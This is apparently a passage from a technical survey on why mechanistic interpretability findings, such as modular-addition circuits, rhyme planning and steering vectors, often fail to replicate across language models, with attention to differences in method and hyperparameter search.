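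$$Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The extra factor depends on how far apart $a$ and $b$ are. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre. Their sums are different, but a single pizza cannot tell the pairs apart, while the clock algorithm can.

Networks with fixed attention and networks with ordinary attention both got every sum right, so accuracy could not distinguish them. Zhong and colleagues instead measured how strongly the score of the right answer depended on the distance between $a$ and $b$, on a scale from 0 (the distance determines it) to 1 (the distance is irrelevant). The result was 0.17 for a network with fixed attention and 0.85 for one with ordinary attention. When they cut each network down to one circle at a time, the fixed-attention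 network failed completely at certain distances, while the accuracy of the other did not depend on distance. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores, and the clock formula explained 75%.

They also identified a cause by mixing fixed and ordinary attention in different proportions. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched at a higher share. This holds for networks with circular arrangements, which were only about a third of the one-layer networks that learned the task.

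The pizza account does not explain how the feed-forward block doubles the angle. As *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out, Zhong and colleagues had confirmed the doubling by running every possible input through the block, which shows only what the block computes.

### Whether they differ depends on the level of description

Two papers in 2025, by largely the same team, argued that the clock and the pizza are not rival algorithms after all. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, compared both types of transformer with plain feed-forward networks. In all of them, nearly every neuron in the first layer responded to the sum of two waves of the same frequency, one in $a$ and one in $b$:

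$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi f a}{n} + \phi_a\right) + \cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi f b}{n} + \phi_b\right)$$

Here $n$ is the modulus, $f$ is the frequency, and $\phi_a$ and $\phi_b$ shift the waves. Such a neuron narrows the answer down to a group of numbers, and neurons with other frequencies narrow it down further. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which finds a number from its remainders. If a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors except 1, so the networks use approximate groups instead of exact ones. McCracken and colleagues treat the clock and the pizza as two implementations of this strategy, much as two programs can run the same search with different data structures.

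A description this abstract is easy to satisfy. McCracken and colleagues define an approximate group so broadly that every wave-shaped neuron picks one out, as they acknowledge in their proof. Their evidence is therefore mainly evidence that the neurons are wave-shaped. That evidence is good, because networks often kept their accuracy when the researchers replaced the neurons with fitted waves. Their theory also predicted that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their counts matched this prediction.

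In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that the clock and the pizza no longer count against the universality hypothesis. They downloaded two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained, one of each type, grouped the first-layer neurons by frequency, and plotted the inputs to each group for all 3,481 pairs of numbers. Both networks produced the same flat disc, the shape that midpoints make, whereas the clock as originally described would have produced a circle. Only a feed-forward network that received the two numbers side by side, without adding them first, produced a different shape, a doughnut-shaped surface.

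The differences that Zhong and colleagues measured remain. Their own figure for the ordinary network was 0.85 rather than 1, which left room for some influence of distance. The two types of network also differ in the newer analysis, by about 0.02 on a measure of how their neurons are distributed, while each differs from the simplest feed-forward network by about 0.1. With hundreds of networks to compare, even the smaller gap is statistically significant.

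| What one compares | Fixed and ordinary attention |
|---|---|
| Answers | The same: both always right |
| Effect of distance on the right answer's score | Different: 0.17 against 0.85 (Zhong and colleagues) |
| Shape of the first-layer representation | Nearly the same: a disc in both (Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues) |
| General strategy | The same: narrowing down by approximate groups (McCracken and colleagues) |

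So two teams could agree on every measurement in the table, yet one could report that the clock failed to transfer to fixed-attention networks and the other that the algorithm transferred perfectly. Which report is more useful depends on its purpose. Predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires knowing how much distance matters, but the general strategy may be enough to explain how networks do modular addition at all. A team attempting a transfer should still choose the level of description before it sees the result, because otherwise it can always find one at which the models agree.

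*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes a way to test whether a measure of sameness can detect a real difference. It starts with several explicit programs for one task, which a person can read to confirm that they differ, and trains networks to carry out each program. A good measure should match networks built from the same program and separate those built from different ones.

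### Naming the difference

Any two models differ in some way, even if only in their random seed, so "the models must differ" can explain away any failed transfer. Psychologists call this the problem of hidden moderators. To pass Lakatos's test, the explanation must identify the difference and predict where else the finding will fail.

Suppose the second team proposes that its target model has no copying head because its training data contained few repeated lists. Then models trained on the same data from other seeds should also lack the head, and a model trained on the same data plus many repeated lists should have it. If half the models from other seeds have the head, the data is not the reason. Zhong and colleagues' account can be tested in a similar way. Anyone can choose the width and share of ordinary attention for a new network with circular embeddings, predict how much distance will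 matter, and then train the network to check.

For language models this is seldom so easy. Few developers release models trained from several seeds, or checkpoints from during training, which is why so much of the evidence comes from Pythia. Nobody outside the company can retrain a closed model with one thing changed. There is also no general theory to use instead. Trott hopes for a kind of family tree of models that would predict which pairs share which mechanisms, and along which axes. Biderman and colleagues want researchers to be able to predict a model's properties from smaller models before training it, but so far researchers routinely do this only for overall prediction error.

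Even when we can name a difference between the models, the failed transfer can turn out to result from how the experiment was done. An obvious possible explanation for the weak effect in Pythia-410M is that many heads share the work. If so, disabling thirty of the relevant heads together should hurt the model far more than disabling six did. But that result would mean that the larger model does depend on such heads, and that the effect was weak because too few of them were disabled.

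## When the method is not the same on both models

The weak effect in Pythia-410M depended partly on how many heads the researchers chose to disable. Researchers have to make similar choices when they apply nearly any interpretability method to a new model, and for some methods they have to rebuild the tool itself.

### What a second team has to rebuild

Transcoders need the most work. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, describe a transcoder for one feed-forward block with two equations:

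$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $h$ is the block's input, $z$ is a long list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and $\hat{y}$ is the transcoder's prediction of the block's output. Training fits the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ to one model. The activation lists in the open models Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B have 5,120, 5,376 and 8,192 numbers respectively, so a matrix from one of them has the wrong dimensions for the others. The second team has to train new transcoders, then look through the new features and decide which, if any, corresponds to the one in the original finding.

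Some studies use *cross-layer* transcoders, which predict a block's contribution to every later layer as well as its own. Training one for a single modest-sized model takes days on a high-end GPU, according to *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026). Hanna and Ameisen add that hardly any open transcoders exist for large models. Outside teams therefore tend to test small models with whatever transcoders they can download. When the original finding comes from a large closed model, these tests differ from the original in both model size and transcoder quality.

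Steering vectors are much cheaper to recompute, but they need rescaling. To push a poem from rhymes with "sick" towards rhymes with "pain", Maar and colleagues subtract the average activation after lines of one kind from the average after lines of the other:

$$v = 1.5\,(\bar{h}_{\text{pain}} - \bar{h}_{\text{sick}})$$

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, repeated this on three small models, each time at a layer four-fifths of the way up. The difference vector had a length of 4 in one Llama model and 116 in a Gemma model, so multiplying both by 1.5 gives pushes of very different sizes. Even after Jacopin allowed for the length, the vector made a Llama model rhyme less often and the Gemma model rhyme more often.

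The same position in the text can also hold different tokens in different models. Ma and Rui (2026) note in *Where's the Plan?* that Qwen and Llama models treat a comma followed by a line break as one token, while Gemma models treat them as two. Patching the token before the line break would therefore affect the last word in Qwen but the comma in Gemma. Prompts need adapting as well. Jacopin's small models never rhymed when given only a first line, but rhymed up to 78% of the time after several lines of verse.

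Some of these adjustments go wrong without anyone noticing. Jacopin's earlier code fed a transcoder activations from after the feed-forward block, although the transcoder had been trained on activations from before the block. As a result, three rhyme features seemed to be active in Gemma, at strengths of 0.98, 0.25 and 0.36, but all three were exactly zero with the correct input. Steering experiments had not exposed the mistake because steering uses only the decoder weights, $W_{\text{dec}}$. Jacopin found it by checking whether the transcoder could reproduce the block's output.

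### One model analysed thousands of times

A transfer attempt changes the model, so it cannot show how much of a disagreement comes from the method. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) isolated the method's effect by keeping the model fixed. It repeatedly searched GPT-2 small, using different settings, for the circuit that completes the sentence about Mary and John.

Mahale varied seven choices:

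- the quantity used to rank connections
- what replaces an ablated activation
- which altered prompts supply the replacement
- the score
- the cut-off for including a connection
- the wording of the prompts
- the random seed that picks the prompts

Every option came from published code. One of the seven ranking methods crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. No circuit passed the cut-off in 8,279 of them, and the other 7,561 each produced one.

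A short program, fixed in advance, then turned each circuit into a claim, such as "early layers, many components". If $n_c$ of the $N$ analyses lead to claim $c$, the probability that two analyses disagree is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

This came to 73.2%. The two most common claims placed the behaviour in many components in early layers (41% of the analyses) and in a few components in late layers (28%). Across all circuit sizes, 48% of the analyses pointed to early layers and 44% to late ones, so two randomly chosen analyses disagree on early versus late about 42% of the time ($2 \times 0.479 \times 0.436$). The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections.

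Those headline figures partly reflect the sizes of the circuits. Of the 7,561 circuits, 2,492 had 10 connections and 2,067 had 10,000. A circuit of 10 connections can share at most 0.1% with one of 10,000, even if the larger circuit contains all of it, and such pairs make up 18% of the total. When Mahale addressed this by comparing only circuits of equal size and dropping size from the claim, disagreement fell to 27.1% on average. Circuits of 5,000 connections or more always led to the same claim, while disagreement at smaller sizes ranged from 34% to 58%.

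Other controls helped less. The most effective single change, using the same score in every analysis, left disagreement at 59.4%. Still, at equal sizes, the discovered circuits disagreed 27% of the time and randomly drawn ones 42%, so the discovered circuits were not just noise.

Circuits with different parts may still do the same job, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found when it varied the inputs. Mahale tested this by recording which prompts each circuit got right. Two circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, but two unrelated circuits with the same overall accuracy would have agreed almost as often by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. So at least in this collection, the circuits were not interchangeable.

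Real teams don't choose settings at random, and a careful second team would copy as many of the original settings as it could. The study also covers only one small model and one task, and Mahale has planned a repeat on Pythia-160M but not run it. Still, the study provides a baseline for transfer attempts. Two teams might place a behaviour in the early layers of one model and the late layers of another, but Mahale often got that kind of disagreement from GPT-2 small alone.

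### Two accounts of how GPT-2 compares years

Changing the tool can also change what the mechanism looks like. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small completes the second date with a later year. Hanna and colleagues explained this in 2023 by studying individual neurons, which lowered the probability of years before the starting year and raised the probability of later ones. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained cross-layer transcoders on the same model to study the same task.

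Some of Goodfire's findings were similar. The most influential features favoured later years and tended to be active in text just before a larger number. But the strongest of them favoured years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would raise the probability of 62 even after 1790. Others worked only in a narrow range, such as one that affected the output only for starting years from 6 to 14 and another only for 11. Some features had no clear counterpart in the earlier account, including one that favoured even numbers after odd ones and one that favoured multiples of five. One influential feature favoured small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

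If Goodfire had used a different model, this would have looked like evidence that the two models compare numbers differently. Since both studies used GPT-2 small, the difference must come from the methods. Goodfire chose its features using the single prompt about 1711, while Hanna and colleagues combined results from many prompts. A feature that only responds to 11 will look important if 11 is the only year in the test. Goodfire suggests that averaging over prompts might remove some of the odd features. It also notes that its measure of a feature's effect was designed for transformers and may not suit transcoders, whose features each write to several layers.

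Changing only the prompts can have a similar effect. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) checked a head in Pythia-160M that earlier work on the Mary-and-John task had labelled a previous-token head. In 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. The label may still describe what the head does on the original prompts, but someone who used ordinary text to find a previous-token head in another model would be looking for behaviour that the original head often doesn't show.

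### A rhyme planned in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The search for rhyme planning has all these problems. A language model could write a rhyming line by *improvising*, choosing the last word only when it gets there, or by *planning*, choosing the last word first and then writing a line that ends with it. In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread. The paper reported evidence of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed Anthropic model.

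They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active at the newline, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The words before the rhyme changed too, which suggests that the model had been writing towards the rhyme.

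To locate the plan, they suppressed both words and injected a feature for "green" from another poem, trying one position at a time. The final word changed only when they did this at the newline. In a separate test on 25 poems, injecting a word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. They found features for a planned word in only about half the poems, and attributed this to gaps in the transcoder or to the model not always planning.

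The model and the transcoder are both private. Jacopin points out that the report also gives no steering strengths or baseline probabilities, so anyone who tries the experiment on an open model has to supply their own.

### The same couplet in small open models

Five months later, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the couplet to Gemma-2-2B. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They counted a feature as planning only if it met two conditions:

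- its output direction had to point to a word still to come
- subtracting it early on had to change the next word and at least one word on the way, and remove the planned word from the line

No feature passed. Features pointing to "habit" had an effect only immediately before the model wrote the word, so Nainani and colleagues concluded that Gemma-2-2B had improvised.

Their procedure can detect planning in this model, since it found features that met both conditions on some programming tasks. In one solution, Gemma wrote a comma after the name of a list because it was planning to write the "1" in a sorting rule later in the line. Without the feature for "1", it closed the bracket instead. This makes the negative result on the couplet somewhat more credible, but they used sparse autoencoders instead of the original cross-layer transcoder, and they looked for features that point to a particular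 word. Gemma's circuit for "habit" also contained features for fragments of sound, and a plan to end on a certain sound, with no word chosen yet, could fail their first condition.

Maar and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion with their steering vectors. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and reported planning in all of them. Adding the vector at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme of the second line in every model. This alone isn't strong evidence of planning, because the last word sets the rhyme, and a model that improvises by looking back at that word when it produces the rhyme would respond in the same way.

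Maar and colleagues' better evidence comes from the words leading up to the rhyme. They removed the first line and the final word of the second, then had the model fill in that final word again. It produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, and after steering it tended towards the new rhyme at a similar rate. So the middle of the line already led up to the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen studied much the same question in Qwen3 models, one of the families Maar and colleagues tested, but they kept the first line in place and continued steering during the test. They found that lines written under steering suited the new rhyme no better than the original lines did. The two studies reached different conclusions about planning in overlapping sets of models, using different measurements.

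### Jacopin's test of the newline

In September 2026 Jacopin published the closest outside test so far of the claim about the newline. It covered seven combinations of four open models (0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters) and six transcoders. Almost every part of its protocol differed from the original.

| | Lindsey and colleagues | Jacopin |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-1.7B |
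| Transcoder | One, private, with 30 million features | Six, open, at least ten times smaller |
| How features were found | By tracing a particular completion back to its causes | By searching for features whose output points to a rhyming word |
| Prompt | Ends at the newline, and the model writes the line | Ends just before the rhyme in the main test, at the newline in a follow-up |
| Steering strength | Not stated | Eight strengths |
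| Score | Whether the final word changes; how often the line ends in the injected word | Probability of the injected word; how often the line takes on the injected rhyme |
| Breadth | One poem for the position test, 25 for injection | One prompt per combination in the main test, more in the follow-ups |

The way Jacopin found features matters most here. A feature whose output points to "rabbit" may well make the model write "rabbit" immediately, and such a feature might do nothing at the newline even in a model that plans. Jacopin had little choice, because no available tool could trace causes through these transcoders on the study's single consumer graphics card.

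Jacopin split the original finding into three claims and tested each.

| Claim | Result in the small models |
|---|---|
| The intervention works at only one position | Held in all seven combinations |
| That position is the newline before the line | Not found |
| Features for the planned word are active at the newline | Not found |

The claim that held is weak evidence of planning. In six of the seven combinations, the effective position was the end of the prompt, just before the rhyme, and in the other it was one token earlier. A model that chose the rhyme without planning would respond there too. Random features also had their greatest effect at the end of the prompt, though that effect was much smaller. The injected word became likely enough to change what the model wrote in only two of the seven combinations, with probabilities of 0.48 and 0.85.

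These prompts ended just before the rhyme, so the model had nothing to plan. Jacopin therefore ran a follow-up in which the prompt ended at the newline and the model had to write the whole line. Injecting "around" at the newline in Gemma 2 2B made "around" the *first* word in 703 of 720 lines. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out." The injection's effect had gone by the time the model reached the rhyme.

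Among lines that did not contain the injected word, the number with the injected rhyme fell from 17 to 0. This drop was easy to miss because the scoring also counted lines that start with "around" and repeat it at the end. With those lines included, the total rose from 21 to 38 out of 720, which looks like a small success.

Jacopin's last experiment used no transcoder, so a poor choice of features cannot explain its result. Jacopin used pairs of poems that were identical through the third line except for that line's last word, so their fourth lines needed different rhymes. In Gemma 2 2B, Jacopin replaced all the activations at the newline, in every layer, with those from the other poem. The rhyme switched to the other poem's in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 of 1,260 without the replacement. This difference could easily be chance ($p = 0.12$), and the experiment was large enough to detect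 a rate of 1.4%. Gemma rhymed correctly in only about 28% of the unaltered lines, so a switch rate of 70% was not a reasonable expectation, but hundreds of lines could have switched if the newline had carried the rhyme.

Even so, Jacopin calls the result a *boundary condition*, meaning that the effective position is next to the rhyme at this size and with these transcoders. It does not refute the original finding, because Claude 3.5 Haiku is, by Jacopin's estimate, a hundred to a thousand times larger than these models and could plan even if they don't. The replacement experiment worked on only one model, because Llama 3.2 1B hardly ever rhymed on the poems the experiment required. An earlier version of the paper presented improvisation as a finding, but Jacopin withdrew this after reviewers objected that failing to find a plan doesn't establish improvisation.

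This reading seems right, and it also applies to Jacopin's other conclusions. The best probability of the injected word varied from under one in a million to 0.85, which Jacopin attributes to the transcoders rather than the models. But the transcoders for Gemma and Llama came from one source and those for Qwen3 from another, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the transcoder from that of the model. The clearest evidence that the tool matters comes from a single model and transcoder, in Qwen3-0.6B, where swapping the injected feature for another changed the effect from 3.5 to 33,860 times the baseline.

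### One method across many sizes

If size explains the difference between Haiku and the small models, planning should appear as models get larger. Hanna and Ameisen tested this on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, beginning with a simpler kind of planning. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" only if it already plans to write "accountant" next. The two smallest models always wrote "a". The middle ones did better with size, but only the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it.

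This trend comes from the models' answers, so it doesn't depend on the transcoders. The small models failed even though they had the answer. In a similar task about counting animals, they got the number right but wrote sentences such as "there are 1 dog". The transcoders helped explain the trend. They revealed features for words like "accountant" that were active before the models wrote the article. Strengthening these features fivefold made the models that had failed much more likely to write "an".

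Couplets were harder. At 14 billion parameters, Qwen3 rhymed about 60% of the time, and steering could redirect the rhyme about 40% of the time. But the model mostly began the second line without a plan and retrieved the rhyme from earlier text only near the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen therefore report little planning in couplets. They count something as planning only if the intended word also shapes the words before it, so changing the rhyme alone is not enough. Jacopin nevertheless cites the same paper as having reproduced rhyme planning.

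Ma and Rui covered a wider range of model sizes with two methods that need no transcoders. The first was a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict the coming rhyme word from the model's activations. They compared its accuracy at the newline with its accuracy one token later and took the largest gap in any layer. In the Gemma 3 family, the gap rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, the gap was indistinguishable from zero in models of up to 8 billion parameters but clear in the largest model of each family.

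Someone who had probed only Qwen3-0.6B could not have told whether the failure came from the probe, the couplets or the size of the model. The same procedure found the information in larger models, so it can evidently detect it.

But the newline may pick up information about the rhyme by attending to the last word, without the model ever using that information from there. Ma and Rui tested this by patching activations from a poem with a different rhyme into all layers, at either the last word or the newline, and counting how often the second line took on the other rhyme.

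| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the newline in the way reported for Haiku. In its early layers the rhyme depended on the last word, but from around layer 30 it depended on the newline. Ma and Rui traced most of this shift to five attention heads.

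The last-word column makes the zeros much more informative. In Gemma-3-12B, patching changed the rhyme 90% of the time at the last word and never at the newline. The procedure therefore worked in that model, so method mismatch is a poor explanation for the zero. Jacopin's replacement experiment had no such comparison within the model, because its control patches were all expected to have no effect. Ma and Rui's numbers rest on only five pairs of poems, but the gap between 0% and 67% is too large for that to matter much.

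The table is also evidence that size is not the whole explanation. Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B but barely responded at the newline. Maar and colleagues found a similar pattern by steering. The newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma3 27B and the much smaller Gemma2 9B, and not in Qwen3-32B. Something else about these two Gemma models must matter, perhaps their architecture or training, but nobody has identified it yet. So although Jacopin's small models may well have been too small, a larger one would not necessarily have behaved like Haiku.

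## When the original was tuned more than the transfer attempt

A team can miss an effect that its model has, even with a suitable tool, if it tries too few settings. For example, the "animal" steering vector from the first section makes a model continue a list of colours with "horse". Suppose the original team tried the vector at five layers, with ten strengths and four prompt wordings, and reported the best of the 200 combinations. The second team's model has more layers and larger activations, so the best setting from the original doesn't carry over directly. The second team tries only 20 combinations, using one layer, ten strengths and two wordings, and its model never writes "horse".

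Researchers also search over other choices, such as how many attention heads to include, which concepts to steer towards and how large a change counts as an effect. Prompt wording can matter too. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built vectors from seven types of prompt. The vectors often pointed in different directions, and no type clearly worked best. A later section returns to the choice of layer, in a test on a Llama model with 405 billion parameters.

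Researchers often don't report how much tuning they did. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) checked 50 papers from a 2018 conference on language processing. Researchers gave at least some of their best settings in 74% of the papers, but they gave the number of settings they had tried in only 10% and the ranges they had searched in 8%. Reporting may have improved since. A second team that has only the winning setting knows where to start looking but not when it can reasonably stop.

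### Two effects of searching

Let $p$ be the share of settings at which an effect shows up. A team that tries $k$ settings, each picked at random and independently of the others, misses the effect with probability

$$(1-p)^k$$

If 2% of settings work, a team that tries 20 has a 67% chance of missing them all, and a team that tries 200 has a 2% chance. A team needs 149 tries for a 95% chance of finding one that works.

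The Bayesian example in the second section used a guess for the chance that the second team searched too little. The formula can be used to calculate that chance if the original team reports how many of its settings worked. Suppose 4 of its 200 settings worked, and about the same share would work in the target model. The table keeps the example's priors, its 20% chance that the method does not suit the target model, and its 5% chance of an accidental success.

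| Explanation, after a failure | 20 tries | 200 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Too little search | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| Model difference | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Artifact | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Method mismatch | 0.15 | 0.24 |

After 20 tries, too little search is the most probable explanation. After 200 it has almost dropped out.

Trying more settings also inflates the best score by chance. Suppose the vector does nothing and the scores are random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best of 20 scores is about 1.9 on average, and the best of 200 is about 2.7. If the original team tried 200 settings and the second team tried 20, the original team would typically report a larger effect, although neither had found anything. Searching inflates real effects too, because the best of many settings usually owes part of its score to luck. The score would probably drop if someone reran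 the winning setting on new prompts, even in the original model, so a second team has reason to expect a smaller effect than the published one.

Both calculations assume that the tries are independent, but tries at neighbouring settings are not. Strengths of 4.0 and 4.1 will usually have nearly the same effect, so ten closely spaced strengths may be little more likely to succeed than one. But evenly spaced tries can do better than random ones. If the strengths that work form a single block covering 2% of the range, 50 evenly spaced strengths are certain to hit it, while 50 random ones would miss it 36% of the time. The number of tries is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the team spread them.

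### Reporting the search

The standard way to report search effort is a curve that Dodge and colleagues proposed. A team tries $B$ settings at random and records every score. For each number of tries $n$ up to $B$, it then estimates how good the best of $n$ tries would be on average:

$$\hat{E}_n = \sum_v v\left(\hat{P}(V \le v)^n - \hat{P}(V < v)^n\right)$$

Here $\hat{P}(V \le v)$ is the share of recorded scores at or below $v$. The part in brackets is the probability that the best of $n$ tries scores exactly $v$, which happens when all of them score at most $v$ but not all of them score less. The team already has the scores, so it needs no further experiments.

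The curve can show that a conclusion depends on how many settings are tried. Dodge and colleagues compared a simple statistical classifier with a neural network on judging the sentiment of sentences, trying 50 settings of each. The simple classifier had the better expected result for up to about 10 tries, and the network did after that. They also estimated that the expected best result for BiDAF, a model that answers questions about a text, reached its published score only after 55 tries, which took 18 days on a GPU. BiDAF's developers reported no such search. Someone who stopped after a week might have concluded that the published score was wrong.

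Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the formula gives values that are too low on average. Suppose a team tries five settings, and four score 0 and one scores 0.6. The best of the five is plainly 0.6, but the formula gives 0.40 for $n = 5$. It treats the five tries as draws that can repeat, so about a third of the time it misses the good setting. Tang and colleagues' corrected version averages over sets of $n$ different tries:

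$$\hat{U}_n = \frac{1}{\binom{B}{n}} \sum_{j=n}^{B} \binom{j-1}{n-1}\, v_{(j)}$$

where $v_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th lowest score. For the five settings this gives 0.6. The error can reverse a comparison. In one of their simulations, with 25 tries per model, the original formula put the worse of two networks ahead once $n$ reached 20. They also found that the usual way of adding error bars, by resampling the scores, works badly here. Intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only about 70% of the time by $n = 20$.

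The original curve helps in judging a transfer attempt because it shows what the original team would have found with the second team's number of tries. If the curve is still close to zero at 20 tries, a failure after 20 tries in another model is no surprise. But the curve only describes random search. Many researchers adjust settings by hand after seeing each result, and no curve can show how much their experience helped.

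### Function vectors and DoLa

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of search in transfer attempts. It retested three steering methods on up to 36 open models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The original studies had each used only a few models.

One method uses *function vectors*, which Todd and colleagues introduced in 2024. If a prompt contains pairs such as "hot, cold" and "big, small", a language model will usually follow the next word with its opposite. To make a function vector, a researcher averages each attention head's output over many such prompts, ranks the heads by how much they help the model answer correctly, and adds up the averages for the top $n$ heads. Adding this vector to the activations at one layer, with strength $\alpha$, should make the model give opposites even when the prompt contains no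 examples.

Da Silva and colleagues tried this on eleven tasks, including opposites, past tenses, capital cities and translation. They compared the model's accuracy with its *five-shot* accuracy, which is its accuracy when the prompt contains five examples. They first used default settings close to the original ones, with a strength of 1 and two choices for the number of heads. Then they tried eight strengths and eight numbers of heads, from 2 to 1,024. Both times, they tested every layer and kept the best result. For a model with 32 layers, that means 64 combinations with the default settings and 2,048 in the full search.

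| Share of model-task pairs that reach at least | 50% of five-shot accuracy | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, full search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

The second method, *task vectors*, replaces the activations at one layer with those from a prompt that contains examples, so the only setting to tune is which layer to use.

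With function vectors, the full search turned about a third of the pairs from failures into successes at the 90% level. In Mistral 7B, for example, the vector for the capital-cities task had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of all the heads in the model. GPT-J, which Todd and colleagues had studied extensively, needed only 2 of its 448 heads. A team that copied the GPT-J settings would have reported a failed transfer to Mistral, when it had shown only that a handful of heads is not enough in that model.

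The 52% is probably somewhat too high, because Da Silva and colleagues picked the best setting using the same 50 word pairs on which they reported the score. If the true accuracy is 50%, a score based on 50 pairs has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, and the best of 2,048 settings will tend to be a lucky one. This upward bias makes the remaining failures more convincing, since 24% of the pairs still did not reach half of the five-shot accuracy. Da Silva and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' architecture, such as the number of layers or vocabulary size, and found no clear pattern.

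The third method, *DoLa*, is meant to make models more truthful. Chuang and colleagues, who introduced it, reported results only for the first Llama family. A researcher can convert the activations at any layer into next-token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. DoLa picks the earlier layer whose probabilities differ most from the final ones and gives each token the score

$$F = \log \frac{q_{\text{final}}}{q_{\text{earlier}}}$$

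so it favours tokens that became more probable in the later layers. The assumption is that factual knowledge comes in late. The settings are the range of layers to pick from and a cut-off that excludes improbable tokens.

Da Silva and colleagues tested four ranges and then six cut-offs on each of ten models. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, the best settings raised the accuracy of Llama 7B from 26% to 32% and Pythia from 23% to 26%. No other model clearly improved, and Qwen 2 72B fell from 44% to 39%. On a second test, FACTOR, Llama 7B rose from 58% to 63% and Pythia fell from 51% to 48%. No other model changed by more than one percentage point.

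Even in Llama 7B, DoLa improved the TruthfulQA score only when the cut-off was zero. The other five cut-offs gave scores between 23% and 26%, no better than the model without DoLa. On FACTOR, those five cut-offs improved the score, while a cut-off of zero did almost nothing.

Part of the gain that Chuang and colleagues reported came from the scoring. A multiple-choice answer usually has several tokens and is normally scored by adding up their log probabilities. These are never positive, so each extra token lowers the total. Chuang and colleagues added up $F$ instead, which came out positive, so longer answers scored higher. On TruthfulQA the right answer is often the longest. They reported that the share of probability on correct answers rose from 0.41 to 0.64 in Llama 7B, but with proper scoring it rose only to 0.52. As a check, *Steering off Course* left out DoLa and added a constant to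 the model's ordinary scores to favor longer answers. This raised the share to 0.62, reproducing nearly all of the reported gain.

A wider search therefore repaired many of the failures with function vectors but almost none with DoLa. The DoLa search was much smaller, at nine settings per model, and Da Silva and colleagues point out that many other ranges of layers are possible. But the ranges they tested gave much the same results, so a longer search would probably not have helped. They also found, independently of the search, that in most of the models the right and wrong answers both stay improbable until the same late layer and then become more probable together. Comparing the final layer with an earlier one, as DoLa does, then gives little indication of which answer is right.

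### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

Too little search can also mislead people about a method within a single model. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of steering two Gemma 2 models towards 500 concepts at each of two layers per model. A language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any of them is low. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths, chose the one that scored best on five instructions and reported its score on five others.

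Features from sparse autoencoders scored 0.165 on average. Steering with the difference between two average activations, the method behind the rhyme vectors in the previous section, scored 0.239. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894.

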